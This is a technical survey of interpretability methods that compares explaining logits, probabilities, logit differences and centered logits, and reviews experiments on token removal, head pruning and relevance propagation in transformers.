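Suppose two heads each add 5 to the lead, for a total of 10. Removing either one lowers the probability by 0.007, and removing both lowers it by 0.5. An analyst who removed one head at a time and measured the probability would conclude that neither matters. The model can do without either one, but that conclusion is a poor account of where the answer comes from. Measuring the lead instead would show that each head contributes 5.

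*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) explains logits instead because of the same problem. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares a network's output on an input with its output on a neutral reference input and divides the difference among the input's features. In the paper's example, the logit is x₁ + x₂, and both features are 0 in the reference. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of about 0.5. If both are 100, they split the same rise, and each gets about 0.25. The score of x₁ therefore halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

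Saturation does less harm within a single gradient heat map than when an analyst compares maps or averages them over many inputs. Within one map, the factor p_c · (1 − p_c) is the same for every pixel or word, so it makes the whole map fainter without changing the pattern, unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. In their preliminary tests, its maps rarely differed noticeably from those for the plain probability, because taking the logarithm only divides the gradient by p_c, which is again the same for every pixel. The remaining factor, 1 − p_c, still approaches zero when the model is confident. Log-probabilities do help with unlikely tokens, since raising a lead from −10 to −5 changes the probability by 0.007 but its logarithm by almost 5.

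### Synonyms divide a probability between them

In 2021, Ari Holtzman and colleagues described another problem with probabilities, which they called surface form competition. A model has to divide its probability among all the wordings of an answer, so a good answer can have a low probability when some of the total goes to its synonyms.

Suppose "couch" and "sofa" each have a logit of 2, "chair" has 2.5, and nothing else is likely. "Chair" has the highest probability, 0.45, while "couch" and "sofa" have 0.27 each. But "couch" and "sofa" mean the same thing, so the total probability that the object is a couch is 0.55. If "sofa" were not an option, the probability of "couch" would be 0.38. An attention head that makes "sofa" a likely option therefore lowers the probability of "couch" and appears to count against it, even though both words name the same object.

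Logits don't solve this problem, since "chair" also has the highest logit, though people sometimes use the problem as an argument for logits. The natural fix is to add up the synonyms' probabilities, which gives 0.55. Holtzman and colleagues instead compared an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt, to correct for how common each wording is.

### Explanations that change when the model doesn't

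Raw logits have a different problem, which is that adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax output. A component can therefore raise every logit by 3 without affecting the model's behavior, but an explanation of one raw logit would still attribute an increase of 3 to that component.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to fool Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method that uses gradients to draw a heat map of the parts of an image that support a given class. Lerma and Lucas applied it to a modified version of VGG19, a standard image classifier. The modified network adds up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplies the total by 10 and adds the result to the logit of every class.

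The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. But Grad-CAM's heat maps for its logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The heat maps for its probabilities were the same as the original network's.

Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could arise by accident. Their demonstration doesn't show how often this would happen, since they altered the network on purpose and illustrated the effect with a few images. In plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights sum to zero across classes, so the part that all classes share stays at its random starting value. With many classes, that part is probably small.

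Features that sum to one can cause the same error at the input. Networks that read DNA usually represent each position with four numbers, a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. A neuron with weights of 5, 5, 5 and 6 for the four bases and a constant of −5 gives the same output as one with weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1 and no constant. An explanation based on the weights would credit the first base with 5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. In *Not Just A Black Box*, an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) recommend subtracting the average weight at each position and adjusting the constant to keep the output the same. Both neurons then have weights of −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75.

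### A single logit misses the rivals

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) explains a single logit, then tests the explanation on probabilities. The method takes the vector that the model uses to calculate the target token's logit and passes it backward through the layers, scoring every attention head and neuron in one forward and one backward pass. It explains the logit rather than the probability because the gradient through the final softmax vanishes for confident predictions, and because any error made there would spread through the whole network.

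One of their tests was indirect object identification, a standard task. For example, after an introduction that names Lauren and Laura, the model should complete "Lauren decided to give a kiss to" with "Laura". They restored the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in order of score. The probability of the correct name soon rose above 140 percent of its normal value, then fell as they restored components that work against it.

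Jantsch and colleagues attribute the fall partly to approximation errors and partly to their choice of target, because a score for one logit misses how much the answer's probability rises when a component lowers the logits of competing answers. Their scoring always favors a higher probability, so it counts an overshoot as a success, even though a set of components that is 40 percent more confident than the full model is not a faithful copy of it.

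They say the method structurally misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2. But Wang and colleagues (2022) described these heads as mostly lowering the logit of the correct name, which a score for that logit should register as a negative contribution. A head that lowers only the wrong name's logit would be a better example.

### Logit differences and activation patching

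A common compromise is to explain the logit difference, which is the target token's logit minus the logit of one chosen alternative. Any amount added to both logits cancels out, and lowering the alternative's logit changes the difference as much as raising the target's by the same amount. Like the log-ratio of two attention weights, the difference doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores.

Researchers often use it in activation patching, which tests components by swapping their activations between two prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, describe a typical pair. The clean prompt is "Ashgabat, the capital of", which should lead to "Turkmenistan", and the corrupted prompt begins with "Thimphu" and should lead to "Bhutan". The procedure has three steps:

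1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations from the clean run.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the logit difference moves from its corrupted value toward its clean value.

Suppose the score for "Turkmenistan" minus the score for "Bhutan" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Patching one head raises this difference from −4 to −2, and patching a second head as well raises it to 0, so each head recovers 25 percent of the gap. If these two countries were the only likely answers, the first step would recover about 10 percent of the gap in probability and the second about 40 percent. Both heads change the score difference by the same amount, but the second would appear about four times as important because softmax is steeper between −2 and 0 than between −4 and −2.

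The logit difference also misses some effects, because it stays the same when a head raises both logits equally. A head might raise the logits of all country names because a country name fits the sentence. Suppose "Turkmenistan" has a logit of 4, "Bhutan" has 2 and "the" has 4. If the head adds 2 to both countries, the probability of "Turkmenistan" rises from 0.47 to 0.79, but the logit difference between the two countries is still 2. The logit difference therefore explains why the model chose Turkmenistan over Bhutan, but not why it named a country.

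### Subtracting the average over all classes

DeepLIFT compares the target class with every class at once by centering contributions the way Lee centers attention logits. It subtracts a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each logit. A feature that raises every logit equally then scores zero, as it should. The table compares this with the other choices of what to explain, using four components that act on a model with logits of 4, 2 and 1, where the target class has the logit of 4.

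| What the component does | Target's logit | Centered logit | Logit difference with the runner-up | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 to every logit | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the runner-up by 2 | 0 | +0.67 | +2 | +0.092 |
| Raises the target by 1 and the runner-up by 3 | +1 | −0.33 | −2 | −0.348 |
| Raises the target and the runner-up by 2 | +2 | +0.67 | 0 | +0.032 |

The raw logit does worst in the third row, where it assigns a positive score to a component that nearly halves the target's probability. The centered logit has the right sign in all four rows.

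Centering looks better with only three classes than it would in a language model. It subtracts a plain average, which gives every token the same influence, including thousands that the model would never write in that context. In a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, lowering the closest rival's logit by 2 raises the target's centered logit by only 0.00001. Centering therefore removes the shared constant but barely reflects the suppression of individual rivals. The gradient of a log-probability also subtracts an average, but it weights each token by its probability, so close rivals count for more.

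Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on handwritten digits by erasing the pixels that favored one digit over another, for example to turn an 8 into a 3. They ranked pixels by the difference between each pixel's scores for the two digits. Centering subtracts the same amount from both scores, so it can't affect this ranking. The good results are therefore not evidence for or against centering.

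### Explaining a whole set of probabilities

Shapley values are another popular way to divide a prediction among its features. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. The method requires the prediction to be a single number, so when there are several classes, people usually repeat the calculation for each one.

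*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) replaces these separate calculations with one. Each feature gets a list of positive multipliers, one per class. To combine features, the analyst multiplies their lists together class by class and rescales the result to sum to one.

Suppose the average prediction gives three classes equal probabilities. One feature multiplies them by 4, 2 and 1, and another by 1, 3 and 1. The combined multipliers are 4, 6 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11, gives final probabilities of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. The probabilities add up to one at every step. Noé and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed when each class has its own explanation.

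They prove that this is the only method with three properties, which carry over from ordinary Shapley values. The contributions must account for the whole change from the average prediction to the actual one. Features that always have the same effect must get the same contribution. And when two models are combined, their explanations must combine in the same way. All three properties use log-ratios in place of ordinary addition. The method gives the same result as calculating ordinary Shapley values for the centered logits of all the classes, so the theorem supports centered logits only if you already accept that log-ratios are the right scale.

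The main example is a classifier that sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements. For one versicolor flower, petal width made the largest contribution, a vector of length 1.27 in log-ratio terms. The contribution from petal length measured 1.02, and those from the two sepal measurements were 0.36 and 0.28. Petal length pushed the prediction from setosa toward versicolor, with almost no component in the direction of the third species, virginica.

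Noé and colleagues conclude that petal length doesn't contribute to the probability of virginica. It doesn't contribute to virginica's centered logit, but it does affect the probability. If all three species started at 0.333, a contribution of this size and direction would raise versicolor to 0.58 and lower virginica to 0.28. Anyone who reports log-ratio contributions should avoid describing them as changes in probability.

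The method is also hard to apply to language models. It takes more computation as the number of features grows, and its estimates assume that the features are independent, but words in a sentence depend on each other. The examples have at most ten classes. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the length of a contribution could mostly reflect changes among tokens with almost no probability.

Log-ratios can compare groups of classes. Yamada and colleagues suggest applying their tree-based coordinates to classifier outputs, where the tree could be a hierarchy of meanings. These coordinates compare the groups' geometric means, which doesn't suit synonyms. If "couch" has a probability of 0.5 and "settee" has 0.0001, their combined probability is about 0.5, but their geometric mean is about 0.007.

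### Experiments that compare the targets

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested explanation methods on image classifiers they had trained to switch to a chosen class whenever an image contained a faint watermark. Because the watermark was known to cause the switch, a good heat map for that class should highlight it. They measured how much of the watermark each map highlighted, and whether the classifier still switched after they restored the highlighted pixels to their original values.

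They used nine methods to explain both probabilities and logits on three image collections. Grad-CAM and its variants tended to do better with probabilities. Integrated gradients and other methods that follow a path from a reference image to the actual one did better with logits. Methods that use gradients at the image itself were better at locating the watermark with logits, but neither target was consistently better for undoing the switch.

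Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite. They expected vanishing gradients to be a problem for Grad-CAM, so they favored logits for it and considered probabilities safer for path-based methods. The gradient formula suggests why they may have been wrong. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a single point, where saturation only makes the map fainter, and it benefits from subtracting the other classes' gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the factor p_c · (1 − p_c) changes from step to step. Most of its result therefore comes from the part of the path where p_c is not close to 0 or 1, which may consist of faded images unlike the training images.

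The gap between explaining probabilities and explaining logits narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues think this is because softmax spreads probability more evenly over many classes, but a confident classifier can put nearly all the probability on one class however many there are. It seems more likely that when there are many other classes, the gradients of their logits largely cancel when averaged, leaving a pattern close to that of the target class's logit. The image collections also differ in other ways, such as image size, which may have affected the gap.

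They also tried explaining a contrast between the target class and its rivals. For path-based methods, this did about as well as the better of the two plain targets, but it didn't for basic Grad-CAM or for methods that use gradients at the image itself. The benchmark doesn't test mean-centering because it leaves out DeepLIFT. Its watermark promotes one class, and a feature that works mainly by suppressing a rival could give different results.

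Researchers who look for circuits, the small sets of components behind a specific behavior, tend to choose a target that suits the task. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve tasks on two small language models, using a difference in either logits or probabilities for each. When the model only has to choose between "is" and "are", they use the logit difference. In a broader version of the task, any verb that agrees with the subject is correct, so they add up probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs, just as one can add up probabilities over synonyms. A single logit difference could not replace this sum.

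These two versions relied on very similar components, more similar than those of any other pair among the three subject-verb tasks. This suggests that the choice of target made little difference here, but the sentences also came from the same source, which would make the results alike too.

One of the comparison methods scores components by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the full set of output probabilities changes. This method doesn't require choosing a rival answer, and it detects both a head that promotes all country names and one that suppresses a single rival. But the divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the change helped the correct answer.

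## Which measure predicts the effect of removing a token or a head

If a measure shows what a model attends to, it should help predict the effect of removing a token or an attention head. Researchers have tested this for attention weights, value-weighted measures and distances between attention rows, but not for all three together.

### Removing tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four ways of scoring a token:

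- its attention weight
- its value-weighted attention
- its value-weighted attention divided by the length of the whole layer's output
- the size of its contribution weight, which also takes direction into account

For each head, they averaged a token's score over all the positions that could read it. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens in each layer by setting their value vectors to zero, and measured how much perplexity rose. Comprehensiveness is the rise after removing the highest-scoring tokens, which should be large. Sufficiency is the rise after removing the lowest-scoring ones, which should be small.

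The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the text came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Contribution weights did best on both tests in every model, and raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by vector length helped, dividing by the layer's output helped a little more, and adding direction helped most. The order was almost the same on ordinary web text. In Llama-3.1-8B, using contribution weights also allowed more low-scoring tokens to be removed before accuracy fell on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

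Value-weighted attention equals the distance a head's output moves when one token's vector is set to zero. The experiment removes many tokens at once, and their vectors can cancel, which may explain why value-weighted attention did worse. Suppose three tokens add (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1) and (0.3, 0) to a head's output, for a total of (0.5, 0). Their value-weighted scores are about 1, 1 and 0.3, and their contribution weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Removing the first two together moves the output by only 0.2, while removing the third alone moves it by 0.3.

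The test also puts raw weights at a disadvantage. If a token's value vector is already close to zero, setting it to zero does almost nothing, however large the token's weight is. Because the cutoff applies to a whole layer, a token with a weight of 0.5 in a head that has almost no effect outranks one with a weight of 0.3 in a head that has a large effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good predictions from raw weights after learning how much to count each head, so part of the gap probably comes from differences between heads rather than between tokens. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone used one cutoff for all layers, contribution weights still usually predicted better, but by a smaller margin.

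### What happens when sinks can be removed

In their main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone never removed sinks, which they identified as tokens whose vectors point in almost exactly the same direction as the start marker's. They argue that sinks carry no meaning and that removing them would distort a test of which words matter.

An appendix repeats the test without this protection. Removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights made them collapse more gradually. By the paper's own definition, this result favors raw attention weights, because comprehensiveness is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens does more damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead conclude that attention weights wrongly identify sinks as the most critical tokens.

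Removing the lowest-scoring tokens caused early damage in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most of the measures had wrongly scored some of these sinks as unimportant. The main result is still useful, but it only covers content tokens. Contribution weights best predicted which of those a model could do without.

### Pruning heads that look alike

Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether distances between attention rows can identify redundant heads. For each head, they found the most similar other head in the model. They then removed the 20 percent of heads with the closest matches and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table shows results for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with and without the sink, and for the content distance, which drops the sink and compares log-ratios.

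| Model | Intact | Divergence, sink kept | Divergence, sink dropped | Content distance | Two random sets of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39, 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30, 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 314, 171 |
| Pythia-160M | 131 | 142 | 737 | 722 | 312, 282 |
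| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54, 47 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the sink was far worse than removing heads at random. Dropping the sink prevented most of the damage, and then switching to log-ratios made little difference. The gap between 70.5 and 63.6 is small compared with the variation between runs. On the 3B model, the ordinary divergence did better than the content distance.

On GPT-2 and the Pythia models, by contrast, keeping the sink was clearly better, and in Pythia-1.4B both methods that dropped it did much worse than random removal. Papamichalis and Ruane describe these models as having weaker sinks, but GPT-2 has the same average sink share as Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.68) and the opposite result. Across all ten models and three levels of pruning, random removal beat the content distance in 15 of 30 comparisons.

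This procedure can remove both heads in a similar pair, leaving neither to do the job. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore tried a version that compares heads only within a layer and keeps one of each pair. The content distance then did best on both Llama models and on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with perplexities of 45.0, 23.4 and 26.9. But on GPT-2 its perplexity averaged 449, with a standard deviation of 271 across three runs, compared with 71 for the divergence with the sink kept. On Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the pruning procedure raised perplexity from 70.5 to 2,642 for the divergence with the sink dropped. It's hard to recommend any of these measures for pruning a new model.

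### An attempt to predict which measure will work

Papamichalis and Ruane looked for a rule to predict whether to keep the sink. If every head has a similar sink share, the share does little to distinguish heads, so dropping the sink should help. If the shares vary a lot, they may distinguish real types of head. For all nine language models, the coefficient of variation of the sink share across heads was at most 0.36 where dropping the sink worked better and at least 0.42 where keeping it did.

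They fixed these thresholds and recorded predictions for three new models before pruning them.

| Model | Coefficient of variation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.51 | Keep the sink | Correct |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.42 | None, too close to the boundary | Keeping the sink did best |
| OPT-125M | 0.28 | Use the content distance | Wrong, keeping the sink did best |

In DistilGPT2, perplexity rose from 67 to 105 with the sink kept, and to 1,161 under the same divergence with the sink dropped. The failure was milder on OPT-125M, where perplexity was 47 for the intact model, 57 for the best method and 69 for the content distance.

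Papamichalis and Ruane now present the rule as a description of the original models, which seems right. Keeping the sink worked best in all three new models, so always keeping it would have worked better than following the rule. But these models are all very small, and dropping the sink had helped most in models with more than a billion parameters.

### Scoring heads by what they write

Two heads with similar attention rows can produce different outputs, so similar rows are weak evidence that one head can replace another. Other researchers have tested whether looking at a head's output helps.

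Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for identifying idle heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the heads each score identified to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU. When they chose heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token, they could remove 4.6 percent of heads on average while staying within 1 percent of the original accuracy. With the best of the other 11 scores for each model, they could remove 12.2 percent.

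Picking the best score for each model after seeing the results inflates the second figure. But one score, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, was the best in 8 of the 14 models. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, it identified 19.5 percent of heads as removable, compared with 1.5 percent for the first token's share of attention. The first token's share was slightly better in three models, including Qwen2.5-14B. So a large first-token share sometimes indicates an idle head, but a short output is usually a better sign.

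Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They tested models on questions about one sentence hidden in a long prompt, where the answer depends on the sentence's meaning and can't be copied from it. They scored each head by how much the vectors it takes from that sentence raise the answer's logit, minus a length-adjusted figure for the rest of the prompt. As a control, they applied the same formula to attention weights alone.

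They then disabled the top 50 heads picked by each method and measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 0.401 to 0 with the full method and to 0.148 with the control. In Qwen3-32B, it fell to 0.077 with the full method and 0.346 with the control. The full method also did better on one Gemma model, and the two were about equal on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B the control did better, lowering the score to 0.118 after 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for the full method. Including what a head writes therefore helped in three of the six models, fewer than one might expect given how poorly raw weights did in the token tests.

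The removal test may also be circular, because the method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them should lower it. Gema and colleagues reply that disabling the 50 lowest-scoring heads did little harm, even though those heads also had large effects on that logit. This only partly answers the objection, because a head can score low by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the relevant sentence, and nobody would expect removing such a head to hurt.

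*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports smaller and more mixed differences in a classification task. Removing six heads lowered F1 by only 0.007 to 0.015, whether the heads were chosen by the direction of their output, their contribution or both. Using both lowered F1 the most for one group of examples, while using direction alone lowered it the most for the other.

### Tracing relevance back through softmax

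Relevance propagation is meant to approximate the effect of removing each token, using a single backward pass. It starts with the output score and works back layer by layer, dividing the score among the inputs of each operation until every input token has a share.

At an attention head, the method has to divide credit between the attention weights and the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to each and passes the weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the value vectors.

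*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out, which Jain and Wallace had also used. The test masked one token at a time in BERT and recorded the change in the predicted logit. On single sentences from film reviews, the average correlation with these changes was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Treating the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's approach could be better in the early ones.

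This doesn't mean that changes in attention weights are unimportant. Masking a token changes the weights on all the others, and CP-LRP ignores that. The more likely explanation is that AttnLRP includes those changes badly. If Rᵢ is the relevance that reaches attention weight pᵢ, and R is the total for the row, AttnLRP gives the logit zᵢ a relevance of

zᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · R)

You et al. object that this rule relies on the slope of softmax at a single point, so it misses the larger changes that removing a token causes. Another problem is that the formula multiplies by the raw logit. In the first section's row, the logits are 4, 2 and 1. If a relevance of 1 reaches A's weight and none reaches the others, A's logit gets 2 · (1 − 0.114), or 1.77. Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves the attention weights and the head's output unchanged, but A's logit then gets −1.77, so the formula now counts A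 as opposing the answer instead of supporting it.

You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products has a similar flaw. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 by multiplying 2 and 3 first, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

The advantage of CP-LRP also depends on the test. You et al. compared masking the least relevant words first with masking the most relevant words first. AttnLRP did slightly better on single sentences (0.83 to 0.79), while CP-LRP did better on full reviews (6.75 to 6.36).

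### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (*DeltaTrace*, 2026) include changes in the attention weights without relying on a single slope. They run the model twice with the same response, once on the original prompt and once with all the tokens they want to explain replaced by end-of-text markers. They then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. A token's score is positive if it supports the response and negative if it opposes it.

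For a head, the change in the output equals the average weights times the change in the value vectors, plus the change in the weights times the average value vectors. The averages are over the two runs. For softmax, the rule is

Δpᵢ = ℓᵢ · (Δzᵢ − average Δz)

where ℓᵢ is the change in a weight divided by the change in its logarithm, and the average counts each token in proportion to its ℓ. In the first section's example, only the sink's logit changes, from 4 to 5. The average change is then 0.896 and A's ℓ is 0.075, so the rule gives a fall of 0.068 in A's weight, which is the actual fall. The slope at the starting point would predict a fall of 0.096. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference, so this rule avoids AttnLRP's problem.

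Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with the marker in 20 steps and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace scored best on 10 tasks. On math problems, its area under the curve was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, another recent method (lower is better). DeltaTrace also beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with layers that compress the text into a memory.

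In six of the tasks, values are hidden in a long prompt, each labeled with a key. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on the three tasks that ask for several values of one key, but worse on the three that ask about several different keys. With eight keys, DeltaTrace had the worse area, 0.429 compared with 0.352, even though it found 13.6 percent of the relevant text and FlashTrace found only 7.7 percent. So a method can find more of the relevant text and still be worse at predicting the effect of removing it.

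The deletion test also favors DeltaTrace because it uses the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison run. DeltaTrace's scores always add up to the total change, but this doesn't show that each token gets the right share. For example, when weights and value vectors change together, dividing their joint effect equally is a convention.

### Limits of removal tests

A model with zeroed vectors or a prompt full of end-of-text markers is in a state it probably never encountered in training. The damage from a removal may therefore partly reflect how badly the model handles strange inputs, rather than how much it normally uses the missing part. You et al. acknowledge this problem with their own masking. Gema et al. tried to reduce it by replacing each head's query with its average query instead of setting the head's output to zero. The head still attends to something and writes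 a fairly typical vector, but its query no longer depends on the question.

Other heads may also compensate for a missing one, so removing heads one at a time can make each look dispensable. Gema and colleagues say that their top heads matter as a group and may not matter individually. When they ranked heads by activation patching instead, the new top 10 for Qwen3-8B shared only 2 heads with the original. But compensation isn't always a serious problem. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) estimated each head's effect only from what it adds directly to the output logits, ignoring how later layers respond. These estimates closely matched the effects of actually removing the heads.

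No published experiment seems to compare log-ratios directly with value-weighted measures. Papamichalis and Ruane leave value-weighted versions of their distances to future work, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't test log-ratios. Within one attention row, though, log-ratios necessarily rank tokens in the same order as the raw weights, so they can't be better at choosing which tokens to remove from that row. The two rankings can differ only when an analyst averages over several rows or compares tokens across heads. For pruning, it remains unknown whether comparing heads by their contribution weights would have avoided the failures on Llama and GPT-2.
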